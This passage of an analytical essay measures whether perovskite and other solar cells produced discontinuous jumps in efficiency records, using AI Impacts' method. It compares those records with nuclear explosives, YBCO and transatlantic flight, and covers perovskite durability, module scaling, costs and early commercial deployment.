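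- Silicon probably took the lead in 1986, when Stanford University reached 27.5 percent under concentrated light.
- Gallium arsenide seems to have regained it within a few years, with another Varian cell.
- III-V multijunction cells took over by the mid-1990s and have kept the lead ever since.

The order of the leading cells in the 1980s is uncertain because their efficiencies were close and the chart prints values only for current records. If Stanford's cell never led, the lead passed from one family of cells to another only once.

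None of these changes looks like a jump. The Stanford cell owed most of its improvement to light trapping, which keeps weakly absorbed light inside the silicon for longer. *27.5-percent silicon concentrator solar cells* gives 29 percent as the projected efficiency of a mature silicon cell under concentrated light, so silicon had little room for a jump. Multijunction cells also began modestly, with early two-junction records from North Carolina State University and Varian, and took years to reach the top of the chart. For the 1980s, this judgement is based on the general course of the lines, because the records were so few and far apart that a small jump could easily be missed.

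Over longer periods the overall record has risen steadily. It rose from Stanford's 27.5 percent in 1986 to 41.6 percent in 2009, or about 0.6 points a year, and then to 47.6 percent by May 2022, or about 0.5 points a year. It has not changed since. Most changes of leader took place within the III-V family. PV Tech's *NREL confirms Spectrolab solar cell hits new conversion efficiency record of 41.6%* describes a typical one, in which the Boeing subsidiary Spectrolab beat the Fraunhofer Institute's 41.1 percent by half a point. The lead later went to a six-junction cell from NREL and then to Fraunhofer's present four-junction cell.

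Multijunction cells had also taken the lead by building on an established technology. NREL's early two-junction cells put gallium indium phosphide, which has a wider band gap, on top of gallium arsenide. Researchers then added a third layer and more, and each addition raised the efficiency limit for multijunction cells.

Perovskite on silicon may also need a third layer to take the record for ordinary sunlight. Its efficiency has risen by 0.6 percentage points a year since November 2023. At that rate it would match the III-V record of 39.5 percent in about seven years, if that record doesn't change. But it would then be at about 92 percent of its theoretical limit, while gallium arsenide, the most refined cell with a single absorber, has reached only 89 percent of its own.

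## Telling a jump from a change of slope

Thanks to perovskite layers, the record efficiency of silicon-based cells has risen more than five times as fast since 2018 as in the decade before. On a chart that covers fifty years, such a change of slope can look like a jump. But a jump puts a frontier many years ahead of its earlier trend in a single advance, so to tell the two apart, we have to count how many years of progress at the earlier rate each advance equals.

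### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a simple way to do this. One takes the gain since the last record, divides it by the average yearly gain up to that record, and subtracts the years that have passed since:

jump in years = (new record − last record) ÷ earlier yearly gain − years since the last record

Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new technology now reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate.

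Subtracting the waiting time keeps a long pause from counting as a jump. If a field makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once, the formula gives zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from a clear trend. When the earlier records are few or erratic, even a jump of many years may mean only that the next record was hard to predict.

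Estimating the earlier yearly gain also takes judgement. The researchers choose where the trend starts, treat it as linear or exponential, and use the average yearly gain between its first and last records. They need at least two earlier records, and they leave out cases where they suspect that older data are missing. If progress speeds up, they generally start a new trend at the third fast point, because one or two fast steps could be a fluke.

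Solar cells are not among the 21 areas of technology in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020). They are also missing from the group's *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020), which lists suggestions it had examined only partly or not at all. The investigation's method is easy to apply to solar records, but the result depends heavily on which cells one counts.

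### One absorber, thin films and two absorbers

Perovskites can't have caused a jump among cells with one absorber, because they have never led that class, even with III-V materials left out.

The perovskite line has no substantial jump either. The best candidate is the first long-lasting solid cell, which reached 9.7 percent in August 2012. The record had risen from 3.8 percent in 2009 to 6.5 percent in 2011, or about 1.3 points a year. At that rate, the further gain of 3.2 points would have taken about two and a half years. It took roughly one, so the new cell was only about a year and a half ahead of the trend. When a line is already rising quickly, even a big gain does not put it far ahead of its trend.

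Perovskites took the record for polycrystalline thin films. CIGS had been gaining about 0.3 points a year and stood at 22.9 percent in early 2019, when KRICT's perovskite cell reached 24.2 percent. Even if perovskites had covered that 1.3-point gap in one step, the gain would have equaled only about four years of progress at that rate. Starting the trend around 2000, when CIGS was near 19 percent, lowers the rate to about 0.2 points a year and raises the equivalent to six years, which is still not a substantial jump.

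Among cells with two absorbers, the III-V record had been rising by about 0.18 percentage points a year and stood at 32.9 percent when KAUST's perovskite-on-silicon cell reached 33.2 percent in April 2023. At that rate, the gain of 0.3 points equals less than two years of progress, before subtracting the time since the last III-V record. LONGi's cell added 0.7 points in November 2023, which equals almost four years of progress. Subtracting the seven months since KAUST's cell leaves a jump of about three years.

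By July 2026 the two-absorber record had reached 35.5 percent, 2.6 points above the last III-V figure. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 14 years, but it took little more than three. The frontier was therefore about 11 years ahead of its earlier trend, even though no single cell had added more than about three years to that lead.

### Cells built on silicon

A small gain represented many more years of progress in silicon-based cells, because silicon had been improving so slowly. Its record rose from 25.0 percent in 1999 to 26.7 percent in 2017, a gain of 1.7 points in 18 years, or 0.094 points a year. In mid-2018, Oxford PV put a perovskite layer on silicon and reached 27.3 percent. At silicon's rate, that 0.6-point gain would have taken 6.4 years. It took a little over a year, so the jump was equivalent to about five years of extra progress. An exponential trend gives almost the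 same answer, because the percentages are so close together.

Late in 2018, Oxford PV reached 28.0 percent, a further gain of 0.7 points in half a year. The average gain since 1999 had by then risen to 0.12 points a year, so 0.7 points equaled nearly six years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the half year that had passed again leaves a jump of about five years.

The correction for the new reference spectrum also affects these figures. With the 1999 cell's original value of 24.7 percent, silicon would have gained 0.11 points a year, and the jump to 27.3 percent would equal four years of average progress instead of five.

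The result for later cells depends on the trend they are compared with. The table gives the size of each jump, in years, against three trends. The first is the average since 1999, updated after every record. The second is silicon's rate before perovskites, kept fixed. The third is a new trend starting in 2017, which AI Impacts' rule would allow from the third fast point.

| Date | Record (%) | Average since 1999 | Silicon's old rate | New trend from 2017 |
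|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2018 | 27.3 | 5 | 5 | |
| Late 2018 | 28.0 | 5 | 7 | |
| December 2020 | 29.52 | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| 2022 | 31.3 | 7 | 17 | 1 |
| Late 2022 | 32.5 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| April 2023 | 33.2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

Three steps reach ten years when measured against silicon's old rate, but none do against the updated average. Against the new trend, every step from 2020 on is roughly as large as expected. The new trend is the most sensible comparison for the later cells, because by 2020 anyone following the field knew that perovskite on silicon was improving quickly. The table leaves out some HZB records, which would split a few of these steps into smaller ones.

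By July 2026, the perovskite-on-silicon record was 8.8 percentage points above silicon's 2017 record, a gain that would have taken 93 years at silicon's old rate. Just over nine years had passed, so these cells were about 84 years ahead of the old trend. That is close to AI Impacts' threshold for a large jump, but the gain came from a long series of modest steps.

Missing records can also create a jump. PV Tech's *Oxford PV pushes tandem SHJ/perovskite cell conversion efficiency to record 29.52%* (2020) compares the 29.52 percent cell with Oxford PV's 27.3 percent cell, which it dates to around 18 months earlier. The 27.3 percent cell was about two and a half years old by then, and the article omits the 28.0 percent cell from its comparison. Leaving out the 28.0 percent cell would double the December 2020 jump from 8 years to 16, enough to count as substantial.

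It is also hard to choose a trend for land speed records. According to AI Impacts, they were rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year shortly before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 miles per hour each year afterwards. Compared with the average across all earlier records, no car was more than ten years ahead of trend. When AI Impacts divided the history into several trends, it found four jumps of 12 to 25 years. Grace concluded that the more basic development was a series of distinct changes in the rate of progress, and the same is true of perovskite on silicon.

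### How the class can create or remove a jump

The silicon calculation leaves out III-V cells on silicon, which reached high efficiencies before perovskites did. PV Tech's *NREL and CSEM show future promise of dual-junction stacked cell* reports a record cell with a III-V layer on top of silicon that reached 29.8 percent in early 2016. The best plain silicon cell was below 26.7 percent then, so the stacked cell was more than three points ahead. That jump equals roughly 30 years of improvement at silicon's rate.

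This jump is less certain than it looks. It would be smaller if an earlier stacked cell had already passed silicon by a smaller margin. The 2016 cell also had four terminals, and NLR's chart includes only two-terminal cells in the hybrid family. But the Fraunhofer Institute reached about 30 percent with a two-terminal cell by the end of that year, so excluding four-terminal cells probably doesn't remove the jump.

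Unlike the first perovskites, the III-V layers came from a technology that had been developed for decades. The researchers still had to join the layers to silicon, but they didn't have to start with a poor absorber and improve it. A new combination of mature parts can therefore start well above the previous record in its class.

Once III-V cells are included, Oxford PV's 27.3, 28.0 and 29.52 percent cells no longer set records for silicon-based cells, so their jumps disappear. pv magazine's *Oxford PV retakes tandem cell efficiency record* (2020) notes that the last of these cells still put perovskite-silicon tandems ahead of single-junction cells made of any material, including gallium arsenide at 29.1 percent.

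The stacked III-V cell of 2016 was a 30-year jump in its narrower class, but it set no record among all cells with two absorbers, because two-junction cells made entirely of III-V materials had already reached 31.1 percent in 2013.

The classes can also change later. Before NREL regrouped the chart in 2024, a reader could easily have taken silicon and perovskite on silicon as the whole history of silicon-based cells. Someone testing for jumps should choose the class before looking at the results, preferably one that matters for a practical or scientific reason.

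### Why a slow trend makes small gains look large

Multiplying the earlier yearly gain by ten converts the ten-year threshold into percentage points. The real threshold is slightly higher, because a new record also has to cover the gain expected since the last one.

| Class | Earlier gain (points per year) | Gain worth ten years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon, 1999 to 2017 | 0.094 | 0.9 |
| Two absorbers, 2013 to 2023 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
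| Polycrystalline thin films, 2010 to 2019 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Perovskites, August 2012 to December 2013 | 4.9 | 49 |

In silicon, a gain of about one percentage point could be a substantial jump. The stated uncertainty of one 2025 perovskite cell was 0.8 points, so measurement error could account for most of such a gain. When perovskites were improving fastest, a jump equal to ten years of progress would have required a cell far above the single-junction limit.

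Tall buildings are a more extreme example. For more than five centuries after 1311, no structure rose above Lincoln Cathedral, which was about 160 metres high. In 1884 the Washington Monument beat it by about 9 metres. Record heights had increased by less than 2 centimetres a year on average over the previous eleven thousand years, so AI Impacts counts the monument as a jump of more than a century of progress at that rate, even after subtracting the centuries without a new record. The gain was 6 percent, which few people would call a great leap in construction, and AI Impacts did not judge the jump robust.

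The silicon trend before 2018 is better documented than medieval building heights, but it is still best to report the gain in percentage points as well as in years of progress at the earlier rate. The same cell can be described as a five-year step, which sounds important, or as a rise from 26.7 to 27.3 percent, which sounds minor.

### The largest jump physics would allow

The single-absorber record is 29.1 percent and the limit is near 33.7, so a new material could raise the record by at most about 4.6 percentage points, even if its first cell were perfect. A perfect cell would produce about 16 percent more electricity than the record gallium arsenide cell.

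A realistic jump would be far smaller. If a new material had the best possible band gap and reached 89 percent of its theoretical efficiency limit, as gallium arsenide has, its efficiency would be 30.0 percent, 0.9 points above the present record.

Two-absorber cells have more room to improve, since their limit is about 45 percent and their record is 35.5 percent. Closing that gap of at most 9.5 points would equal about 52 years of progress at the rate before perovskites took the lead. Reaching a perfect single-absorber cell would equal 49 years of progress at silicon's old rate of 0.094 points a year. Neither gain could be a large jump by AI Impacts' definition unless the earlier trend had been even slower.

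The efficiency limit for single-absorber cells assumes, among other things, that each photon frees only one electron. A material that freed two electrons from a high-energy photon could in principle exceed the limit, but an ordinary new semiconductor can't, however good it is. The limit is part of the reason perovskites produced no large jump in efficiency, since the leading cells were already close to it when perovskites arrived.

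### Nuclear explosives and the superconductor YBCO

Nuclear explosives could exceed the earlier record by much more. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT needed to do the same job as one unit of weight of that explosive. The highest known value rose from about 0.5 to just under 2 over more than a thousand years, then to around 4,500 with the atomic bombs of 1945.

For this trend, AI Impacts assumed exponential growth, so the calculation compares ratios instead of differences. Chemical explosives had improved about 3.7-fold in 1,142 years, and nuclear weapons then improved on the best of them about 2,400-fold:

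ln(2,400) ÷ ln(3.7) × 1,142 years ≈ 6,800 years

Only three years had passed since the last record, so AI Impacts rounds the jump to 7,000 years. A linear trend would make it nearly four million years. The exact number means little at that scale, but the conclusion holds for any plausible trend.

Grace suggests several features of nuclear weapons that could relate to the size of the jump. They used energy from atomic nuclei, which is typically far more concentrated than the chemical energy in earlier explosives. Scientists seem to have recognised that such weapons were possible only when they were already worth a huge effort, and the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 prices. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material, so engineers couldn't start with a tiny bomb and gradually enlarge it.

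Perovskite cells had none of these features. They use the same physical effect as silicon cells, and a small laboratory can make one cheaply. Even a bad perovskite cell produces some electricity, so researchers could improve the cells gradually from a low starting point.

Even for nuclear weapons, the size of the jump depends on the measure. They were thousands of years ahead of the trend on one measure, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. It calls its cost evidence weak, however.

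The superconductor YBCO, a ceramic of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen, is a closer comparison because it was also a new material. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, had to be cooled to 4.2 kelvin, or about −269 °C. By 1986 the record had risen to about 35 kelvin, an average gain of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 YBCO superconducted at 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. They took one year, so the jump was 140 years.

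YBCO was one of the cuprates, a family of copper-based ceramics. Another cuprate had raised the record from about 23 kelvin to 35 kelvin in 1986. AI Impacts measures that jump as 26 years of progress at the earlier rate, but Grace did not consider it robust because the earlier trend was uneven. The cuprates started above the existing record, and YBCO, their second major discovery, took them far beyond it. The first perovskite cell, by contrast, was less than a sixth as efficient as the best silicon cell of its time.

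According to Grace, before the cuprate jump physicists understood the leading theory of superconductivity, developed in 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. That limit depended on how electrons behaved in the materials known at the time, and the cuprates, which turned out to be different, exceeded it. The single-junction limit for solar cells is more secure, because it follows from thermodynamics and the spectrum of sunlight and applies to any absorber that meets its assumptions.

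YBCO also brought a change of slope, with the record temperature rising by about 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards, 14 times as fast as before. Grace noticed relatively sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends she studied, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. The slope can also change without a jump. When perovskites took the lead, the two-absorber record began to rise about four times as fast, but no single cell made a substantial jump.

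### How common jumps are

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one substantial jump in 20 of them. Most of these jumps were not clear breaks from a clear trend:

| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (at least 10 years) | 88 | 20 |
| Large (at least 100 years) | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

The 14 large and robust jumps came from ten events, because some events affected more than one trend. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for instance, set records for both passenger travel and military transport. The other events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and YBCO.

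The 12 trends with a large, robust jump make up 32 percent of the total. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any year. Only 1.4 percent of new records were large, robust jumps, but they accounted for 14 percent of all progress on average.

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions for trends to study, some by offering a reward for examples, and searched image results for abrupt graphs. It then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. Because this selection was biased towards jumps, AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper limit on how often jumps occur in similar trends. However, it may have missed some jumps because it studied some trends for only part of their history.

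The number of jumps also varied with the kind of measure. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each. Trends in technical features, such as the energy of particle accelerators or the temperature of superconductors, averaged one. Solar cell efficiency is closer to the technical features, because money alone can't make a cell unusually efficient the way it can make a ship unusually large. The study included only eight technical trends, however, so the comparison is rough.

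These rates also limit what we can learn about jumps in general from the solar records. At 0.1 percent a year, we would expect only 0.07 large, robust jumps in four classes of solar cell over the 17 years since 2009. The classes overlap, so they provide even less evidence than four separate technologies would. We would therefore probably find no large jump in them whether or not solar cells improve more smoothly than other technologies.

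## From record cell to product: lifetime, size and cost

In 2014, Oxford PV expected to have perovskite cells on the market within four years, according to Heatmap News' *The Next Big Thing in Solar Technology Is Back* (2026). It sold its first commercial panels, which were perovskite-silicon tandems, in 2024. Its laboratory tandems had already passed silicon's efficiency in 2018, so low efficiency doesn't explain the delay. Buyers expect solar panels to produce power for decades, and perovskites break down much faster than silicon. They are also hard to make at full size, and silicon panels have become far cheaper since 2014.

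### How perovskites break down

A perovskite is a crystal of ions held together mostly by electrical attraction, so it forms easily from a solution but also breaks down easily. Water dissolves the organic ions and makes formamidinium lead iodide turn into its useless yellow form faster. Heat can drive the organic ions out of the crystal. In films that contain both iodide and bromide, light can separate the two, leaving regions with a narrower band gap that lower the cell's voltage.

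The layers around the perovskite can fail too. Particle.news' *Perovskite Solar Cells Gain Ground With 25.2% Certified Cell* summarises a Belgian study in which heat in the dark first damaged the layers that carry charges to the contacts, while light damaged the perovskite itself. The mobile ions that cause hysteresis can also drift into those layers and react with them. In *Reactive reconstruction and embedded passivation of heterointerfaces for intrinsically stable perovskite photovoltaics*, Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe damage at the boundaries between layers as a critical limit on cell lifetime.

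Researchers at the Technical University of Munich found that heating and cooling also damage the cells by creating tension inside the material and altering its structure. Cells can lose up to 60 percent of their performance this way in an early "burn-in" phase, according to PV Tech's *German researchers develop perovskite solar cell weather deterioration solution* (2026). The researchers made the cells more stable by adding bulky organic molecules that hold the crystal together.

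Manufacturers can keep most of the moisture out by sealing the cell between two sheets of glass, but heat and light still get in, and the mobile ions are already inside.

### The standard tests

Large customers usually buy only panels that have passed a series of tests called IEC 61215. In one, the panel spends 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85 percent humidity. In another, it goes through 200 cycles between −40 and 85 °C. To pass each test, the panel must lose no more than about 5 percent of its power.

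The best perovskite panels now pass the IEC 61215 tests. Nanjing University and the company Renshine tested a new surface treatment based on lead carboxylates, which resist moisture better than the usual ammonium salts. After 1,300 hours of damp heat, a panel with the new treatment had lost about 2 percent of its efficiency, compared with 39 percent for a panel with the usual treatment. Central Asia Climate Portal's *Chinese researchers develop perovskite solar module with 22% efficiency* reports that the new panel passed the full IEC 61215 sequence and showed almost no loss after 300 temperature cycles.

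GCL Optoelectronics, another Chinese manufacturer, claims that its panels pass even when the tests last three times as long. But in pv magazine's *Why AI matters for scaling perovskite solar modules* (2026), its founder, Fan Bin, calls stability the main remaining challenge. A production line makes a panel every ten seconds, and he says it is still difficult to make them all equally good.

Passing these tests is weaker evidence of durability for perovskites than for silicon. Engineers developed the tests mainly to find faults that had appeared in silicon panels, such as corrosion and broken connections. The damp-heat test takes place in the dark, but a panel on a roof is hot and brightly lit at the same time. Perovskite-Info describes cells that kept more than 93 percent of their best efficiency over about 5,030 hours of operation and lost about 5 percent in 1,000 temperature cycles. It points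 out that these tests applied the stresses separately, while outdoors they act together.

### The 24,000-hour cell

Researchers also run cells continuously under a lamp at their best operating point. In one of the longest recent tests, a 48 cm² module kept about 95 percent of its efficiency for 5,000 hours, according to pv magazine's *Researchers achieve record perovskite solar module stability* (2026). Tests at high temperatures tend to be shorter. The modules in Peleg's *New molecular spacer improves performance of large‑area perovskite solar modules* (2026) kept 95.6 percent over 2,000 hours at 75 °C. Devices from Hong Kong and Manchester kept more than 95 percent over 1,100 hours at 85 °C, according to TaiyangNews' *Perovskite Solar Cells With Improved Stability*.

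Abate's *Long-term stability for perovskite solar cells* equates 1,200 hours under a standard lamp with one year outdoors. By that rule, 5,000 hours is about four years, and 25 years would take 30,000 hours. The conversion counts only light, and a sunny desert gets far more light in a year than northern Europe.

Lee, Jang and colleagues ran a perovskite cell for 2,000 hours at room temperature, behind a protective covering, and it kept 95.2 percent of its initial efficiency (*Contact-triggered molecular interactions enable structural refinement of perovskite layers in solar cells*). In May 2026, UToledo's *Scientists Lift Solar Efficiency to 26 Percent* credited a University of Toledo team with giving this cell an operating lifetime of more than 24,000 hours "under laboratory test conditions", but that figure comes from a calculation.

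The calculation uses the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a chemical process to temperature:

k = A × exp(−E/k_BT)

Here k is the rate of degradation, A is a constant, E is the activation energy (the energy barrier to degradation), k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Lee and colleagues ran cells at 60 and 100 °C for up to about 140 hours and measured degradation rates of 0.000158 and 0.00828 per hour. From the effect of temperature they estimated an activation energy of 0.947 eV, and calculated that a cell at room temperature would take about 24,800 hours to lose 20 percent of its efficiency.

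This only works if the same process limits the cell at every temperature. The heated cells also had different contact layers from the one that ran for 2,000 hours, because the usual hole conductor, spiro-MeOTAD, doesn't tolerate heat well. At 60 °C, which panels can reach on a hot day, the better cell lost 5 percent in its first 110 hours.

Two simple checks show how uncertain the projected lifetime is. The cell at room temperature lost 4.8 percent in 2,000 hours. At that rate, it would lose 20 percent in about 8,300 hours, a third of the projected lifetime. Putting only the two published rates into the equation gives an activation energy of 1.06 eV and a lifetime of more than 100,000 hours. Degradation often slows after the first weeks, so 8,300 hours may be too pessimistic, but a few days of heating can't establish the true lifetime. *Thermostable Perovskite Solar Cells Enabling Operational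 Lifetime over 25 Years* claims an even longer lifetime, based on accelerated tests in which cells kept 80 percent of their efficiency for 520 hours at 110 °C.

### Results outdoors

Independent outdoor results are less encouraging. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre put two commercial-size perovskite panels outside in northern Italy in June 2024 and measured them for a year. pv magazine's *One-year perovskite solar module testing shows promising outdoor stability* (2026) reports that one panel's efficiency had dropped below 7 percent by May 2025. The other peaked above 15 percent in its first summer and was at 12 to 13 percent the following May. That is a relative loss of at least 13 percent in less than a year, though some of it may have been seasonal. The researchers called the results promising, partly because they had shown they could measure such panels reliably.

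Newer panels may last longer. From March to May 2026, the Nanjing researchers compared a 1-megawatt perovskite system with a 3.5-megawatt silicon one. Per watt of rated capacity, the perovskite panels produced 3.4 percent more electricity in March and 5.8 percent more in May, according to *1300 часов при экстремальной температуре и влажности* (2026), a Russian report on the work. Panels are rated at 25 °C, and silicon probably loses more power than perovskite as it warms up.

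The Central Asia Climate Portal gives the same percentages per unit of area, which is almost certainly a mistake. A perovskite panel with 20 percent efficiency and a 5.8 percent advantage per watt would produce as much energy per square metre as a 21.2 percent efficient silicon panel, and most new silicon panels are more efficient than that. Three months is also too short to measure how fast panels wear out.

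Silicon panels for large solar farms usually carry a 25-year warranty. Tandem PV, a Californian start-up, is aiming for the same with its perovskite-silicon panels and claims that they lose less than 1 percent of their power a year. PV Tech asked the company about independent tests of its figures (*Caelux, Tandem PV announce progress on US perovskite solar modules*). Oxford PV hopes to reach a lifetime of 15 years in 2026, 20 years in 2027 and 30 years by 2030, its chief executive, David Ward, said in pv magazine's *Oxford PV targets 20-year lifetime for perovskite-silicon tandem modules by 2028* (2026).

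### From a few square millimetres to a panel

The most efficient perovskite cell is about 2 millimetres wide, and larger devices made of the same material are much less efficient.

| Device | Area | Efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perovskite cell | 0.05 cm² | 28.0 |
| Perovskite mini-module | 19.48 cm² | 23.9 |
| Perovskite module | 0.081 m² | 24.0 |
| Perovskite module | 0.72 m² | 22.0 |
| Perovskite module | 2.81 m² | 19.6 |
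| Silicon module | 1.9 m² | 26.4 |
| Perovskite-silicon module | 0.17 m² | 31.4 |
| Perovskite-silicon module | 1.7 m² | 29.4 |

The figures for the smallest cell, silicon and the tandems come from version 68 of the efficiency tables, as reported by pv magazine. That edition lists a 0.72 m² perovskite module at 19.3 percent and a 0.08 m² one at 22.1 percent. In August 2026, Renshine and Nanjing University announced 22.0 percent for a module almost the same size as the larger one and 24.0 percent for one almost the same size as the smaller. According to the Russian report, the 22.0 percent result was certified for the module's whole area. The test company TÜV SÜD confirmed the 24.0 percent result, which counts only the aperture area, according to pv magazine's *Chinese scientists achieve record-breaking 24.0% efficiency for meter scale perovskite solar modules* (2026). That module is only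 about 28 centimetres across, although the title describes it as meter scale.

The mini-module in pv magazine's *MicroQuanta achieves world-record efficiency of 23.9% for 19.48 cm² perovskite solar module* (2026) also has a certificate. The largest module comes from the Chinese company UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales. Fraunhofer measured its output, but Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6%* (2026) points out that UtmoLight itself made the record claim and that nobody has published an independent certificate. The module produces about 551 watts, while a silicon module of the same area with an efficiency of 26.4 percent would produce about 740.

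Silicon loses only 1.7 percentage points of efficiency between its best masked cell and its best module, while perovskites lose six points by the time the area reaches 0.72 m². A silicon panel is made of separate cells, so the manufacturer can test each one and reject the weak ones. A perovskite panel is usually one large film, which a laser divides into narrow strips that are wired in series. The lines between the strips generate no power, and because the same current flows through every strip, one weak strip limits the current through all of them.

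Researchers also make record cells with methods that don't suit a factory. They usually spread the solution by spinning the cell, which works for a small square of glass but not for a panel. GCL instead applies it through a long, narrow slot. *Industrially viable manufacturing for commercial perovskite photovoltaic modules* (Tan, 2026) lists uneven films over large areas, toxic solvents and limited reliability as the three main obstacles to selling perovskite panels. Tan works at both Nanjing University and Renshine, so this is an insider's view.

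### Competing with cheap silicon

Crystalline silicon accounts for well over 90 percent of the solar panels sold each year. A little over a decade ago, silicon panels cost roughly five times what they do today, according to Heatmap News. If a company had planned in 2014 to sell perovskite panels at half the price of silicon panels, its planned price would now be about two and a half times the price of silicon panels.

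Lower panel efficiency raises the other costs of a solar farm. At 19.6 percent efficiency, a farm would need 35 percent more panel area than at 26.4 percent to produce the same power, and therefore more land, mounting frames and labour. Perovskite panels would have to be much cheaper than silicon ones to make up for this, and silicon panels are already cheap.

Many companies are therefore developing tandems, which produce more power from the same area. Cheap silicon is less of a threat to them because, according to Ward, the silicon cell accounts for by far the largest share of a tandem cell's cost. Silicon can't stop the perovskite layer from degrading, though, and in a two-terminal tandem a damaged top layer also limits the current from the silicon below, so the claim in CleanTechnica's *New World Record Set For Solar Module With Perovskite* (2026) that silicon gives the tandem its sturdiness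 is only partly true.

A tandem's extra power is worth little if the panel doesn't last. Suppose a 29.4 percent tandem costs the same as a 26.4 percent silicon panel that lasts 25 years, and that both work at full power until they fail. The tandem produces 11 percent more electricity a year, so it has to last 22.4 years to match the silicon panel's total output. Investors value early income more than late income. If they discount future income by 7 percent a year, the tandem has to last only about 19.5 years to be worth as much as the silicon panel. Ward calls a 20-year lifetime critical for selling tandems, which is close to this rough estimate. If the tandem cost more, it would have to last longer.

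### What companies had sold by late 2026

The perovskite installations in operation are small. The power company Huaneng opened a 5-megawatt demonstration plant in Qinghai in August 2025. In late February 2026, a 1-megawatt plant with roughly 7,000 Renshine panels of about 140 watts each opened in Xuwei, on the coast of eastern China. According to pv magazine's *Ground-mounted perovskite solar module testing field goes online in China* (2026), the Xuwei plant is mainly meant to collect outdoor data and share them with the industry, because the lack of such data holds back sales.

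Factories are beginning to get bigger. GCL is starting up its first large production line, with an initial capacity of 500 megawatts a year, and UtmoLight launched a new series of commercial panels in June. Panasonic began selling perovskite panels for buildings in September, but these are pre-production models (pv magazine, *Panasonic begins sales of glass-based perovskite solar panels*, 2026).

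Among tandem makers, Oxford PV was still producing pilot products in January 2026 and planned mass production for 2027. Trinasolar holds Oxford PV's exclusive licence for China. Trinasolar and LONGi have both set records for tandem modules, but the records are not evidence of sales. Tandem PV has opened a factory with a capacity of 40 megawatts a year and planned to send its first panels to customers for trials.

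The American company Caelux makes perovskite-coated glass that other manufacturers can place over ordinary silicon cells. It shipped its first order in 2025, and pv magazine's *Heliene announces commercial production of perovskite tandem modules using Caelux glass* (2026) reports that a factory in Minnesota has begun commercial-scale production. Caelux also claims contracts for 19 gigawatts, more than 3,000 times the combined capacity of the Xuwei and Qinghai plants. Production under the latest contract, with the Indian company GREW, is not due to begin until 2028, according to PV Tech's *Caelux signs 4GW hybrid-tandem module deal with India's GREW*.

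All the factory capacities and contract volumes come from the companies themselves. The contracts are also for panels that nobody has yet produced in such numbers, so they reflect what manufacturers expect more than what they have achieved.

### Threshold entry

Threshold entry happens when a technology improves steadily but can't compete until a second quality, such as lifetime, passes a minimum. Until then, its performance doesn't count towards the frontier. The frontier in this case is

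F(t) = the highest Lᵢ(t) among technologies with qᵢ(t) ≥ q_min

where L is the quality that people compare, q is the second quality and q_min is the minimum. If a technology's L is already well above the frontier when its q reaches the minimum, the frontier jumps, even though neither quality improved suddenly.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is a clear example. Range was the threshold, because a crossing took about 1,600 miles and the first powered aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Grace estimates that if the planes of 1903 had had the range, they would have been at most about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds, too little for a substantial jump. By the time John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, planes had been getting faster for sixteen years, and all of that gain entered the record for crossing speed at once.

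Another crew had crossed in stages a few weeks earlier, but the journey took more than ten days. A fast liner was quicker, so planes that had to stop on the way could not yet compete with ships.

Intercontinental missiles repeated the pattern. Germany's V-2 rocket of 1944 flew at more than 3,000 miles per hour, several times as fast as any bomber, but its range was only about 200 miles, so rockets didn't affect how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic until their range increased more than tenfold. The first intercontinental missile, which reached that range in 1958, was more than ten times as fast as competing bombers, and Grace counts this as a large, robust jump.

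Lifetime is the most obvious threshold for perovskites. If tandem panels with an efficiency of 29.4 percent could reliably last 25 years today, the highest efficiency among panels that last that long would rise three percentage points from silicon's 26.4 percent. Silicon cells have gained about 0.4 points a year since late 2022, so the jump would equal seven or eight years of progress at that rate, or about 32 years at silicon's much slower rate before 2018. The chart of research cells would not show this jump because it has no lifetime requirement.

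Sales could also rise suddenly after years of smooth progress in the laboratory, but probably less abruptly than the speed record did. One flight set that record, whereas a company has to build factories, find customers and convince banks that its panels will last. The threshold also varies between buyers. A building owner who wants panels of a particular shape may accept a shorter lifetime than a solar farm operator would.

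Perovskite sales have not risen suddenly so far. If Caelux delivered all 19 gigawatts evenly over five years, that would be just under 4 gigawatts a year, while the world installs more than 500. Sales could therefore grow very quickly from their present level and still barely affect silicon's market share for several years.

A panel's lifetime is also harder to prove than a plane's range. Alcock and Brown needed only one flight to show that a plane could cross the Atlantic, but a buyer can't wait 25 years to see whether a panel lasts. The panels at Xuwei will have been outdoors for only about two years when production for GREW is due to begin in 2028.

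## What AI records show when a new method arrives

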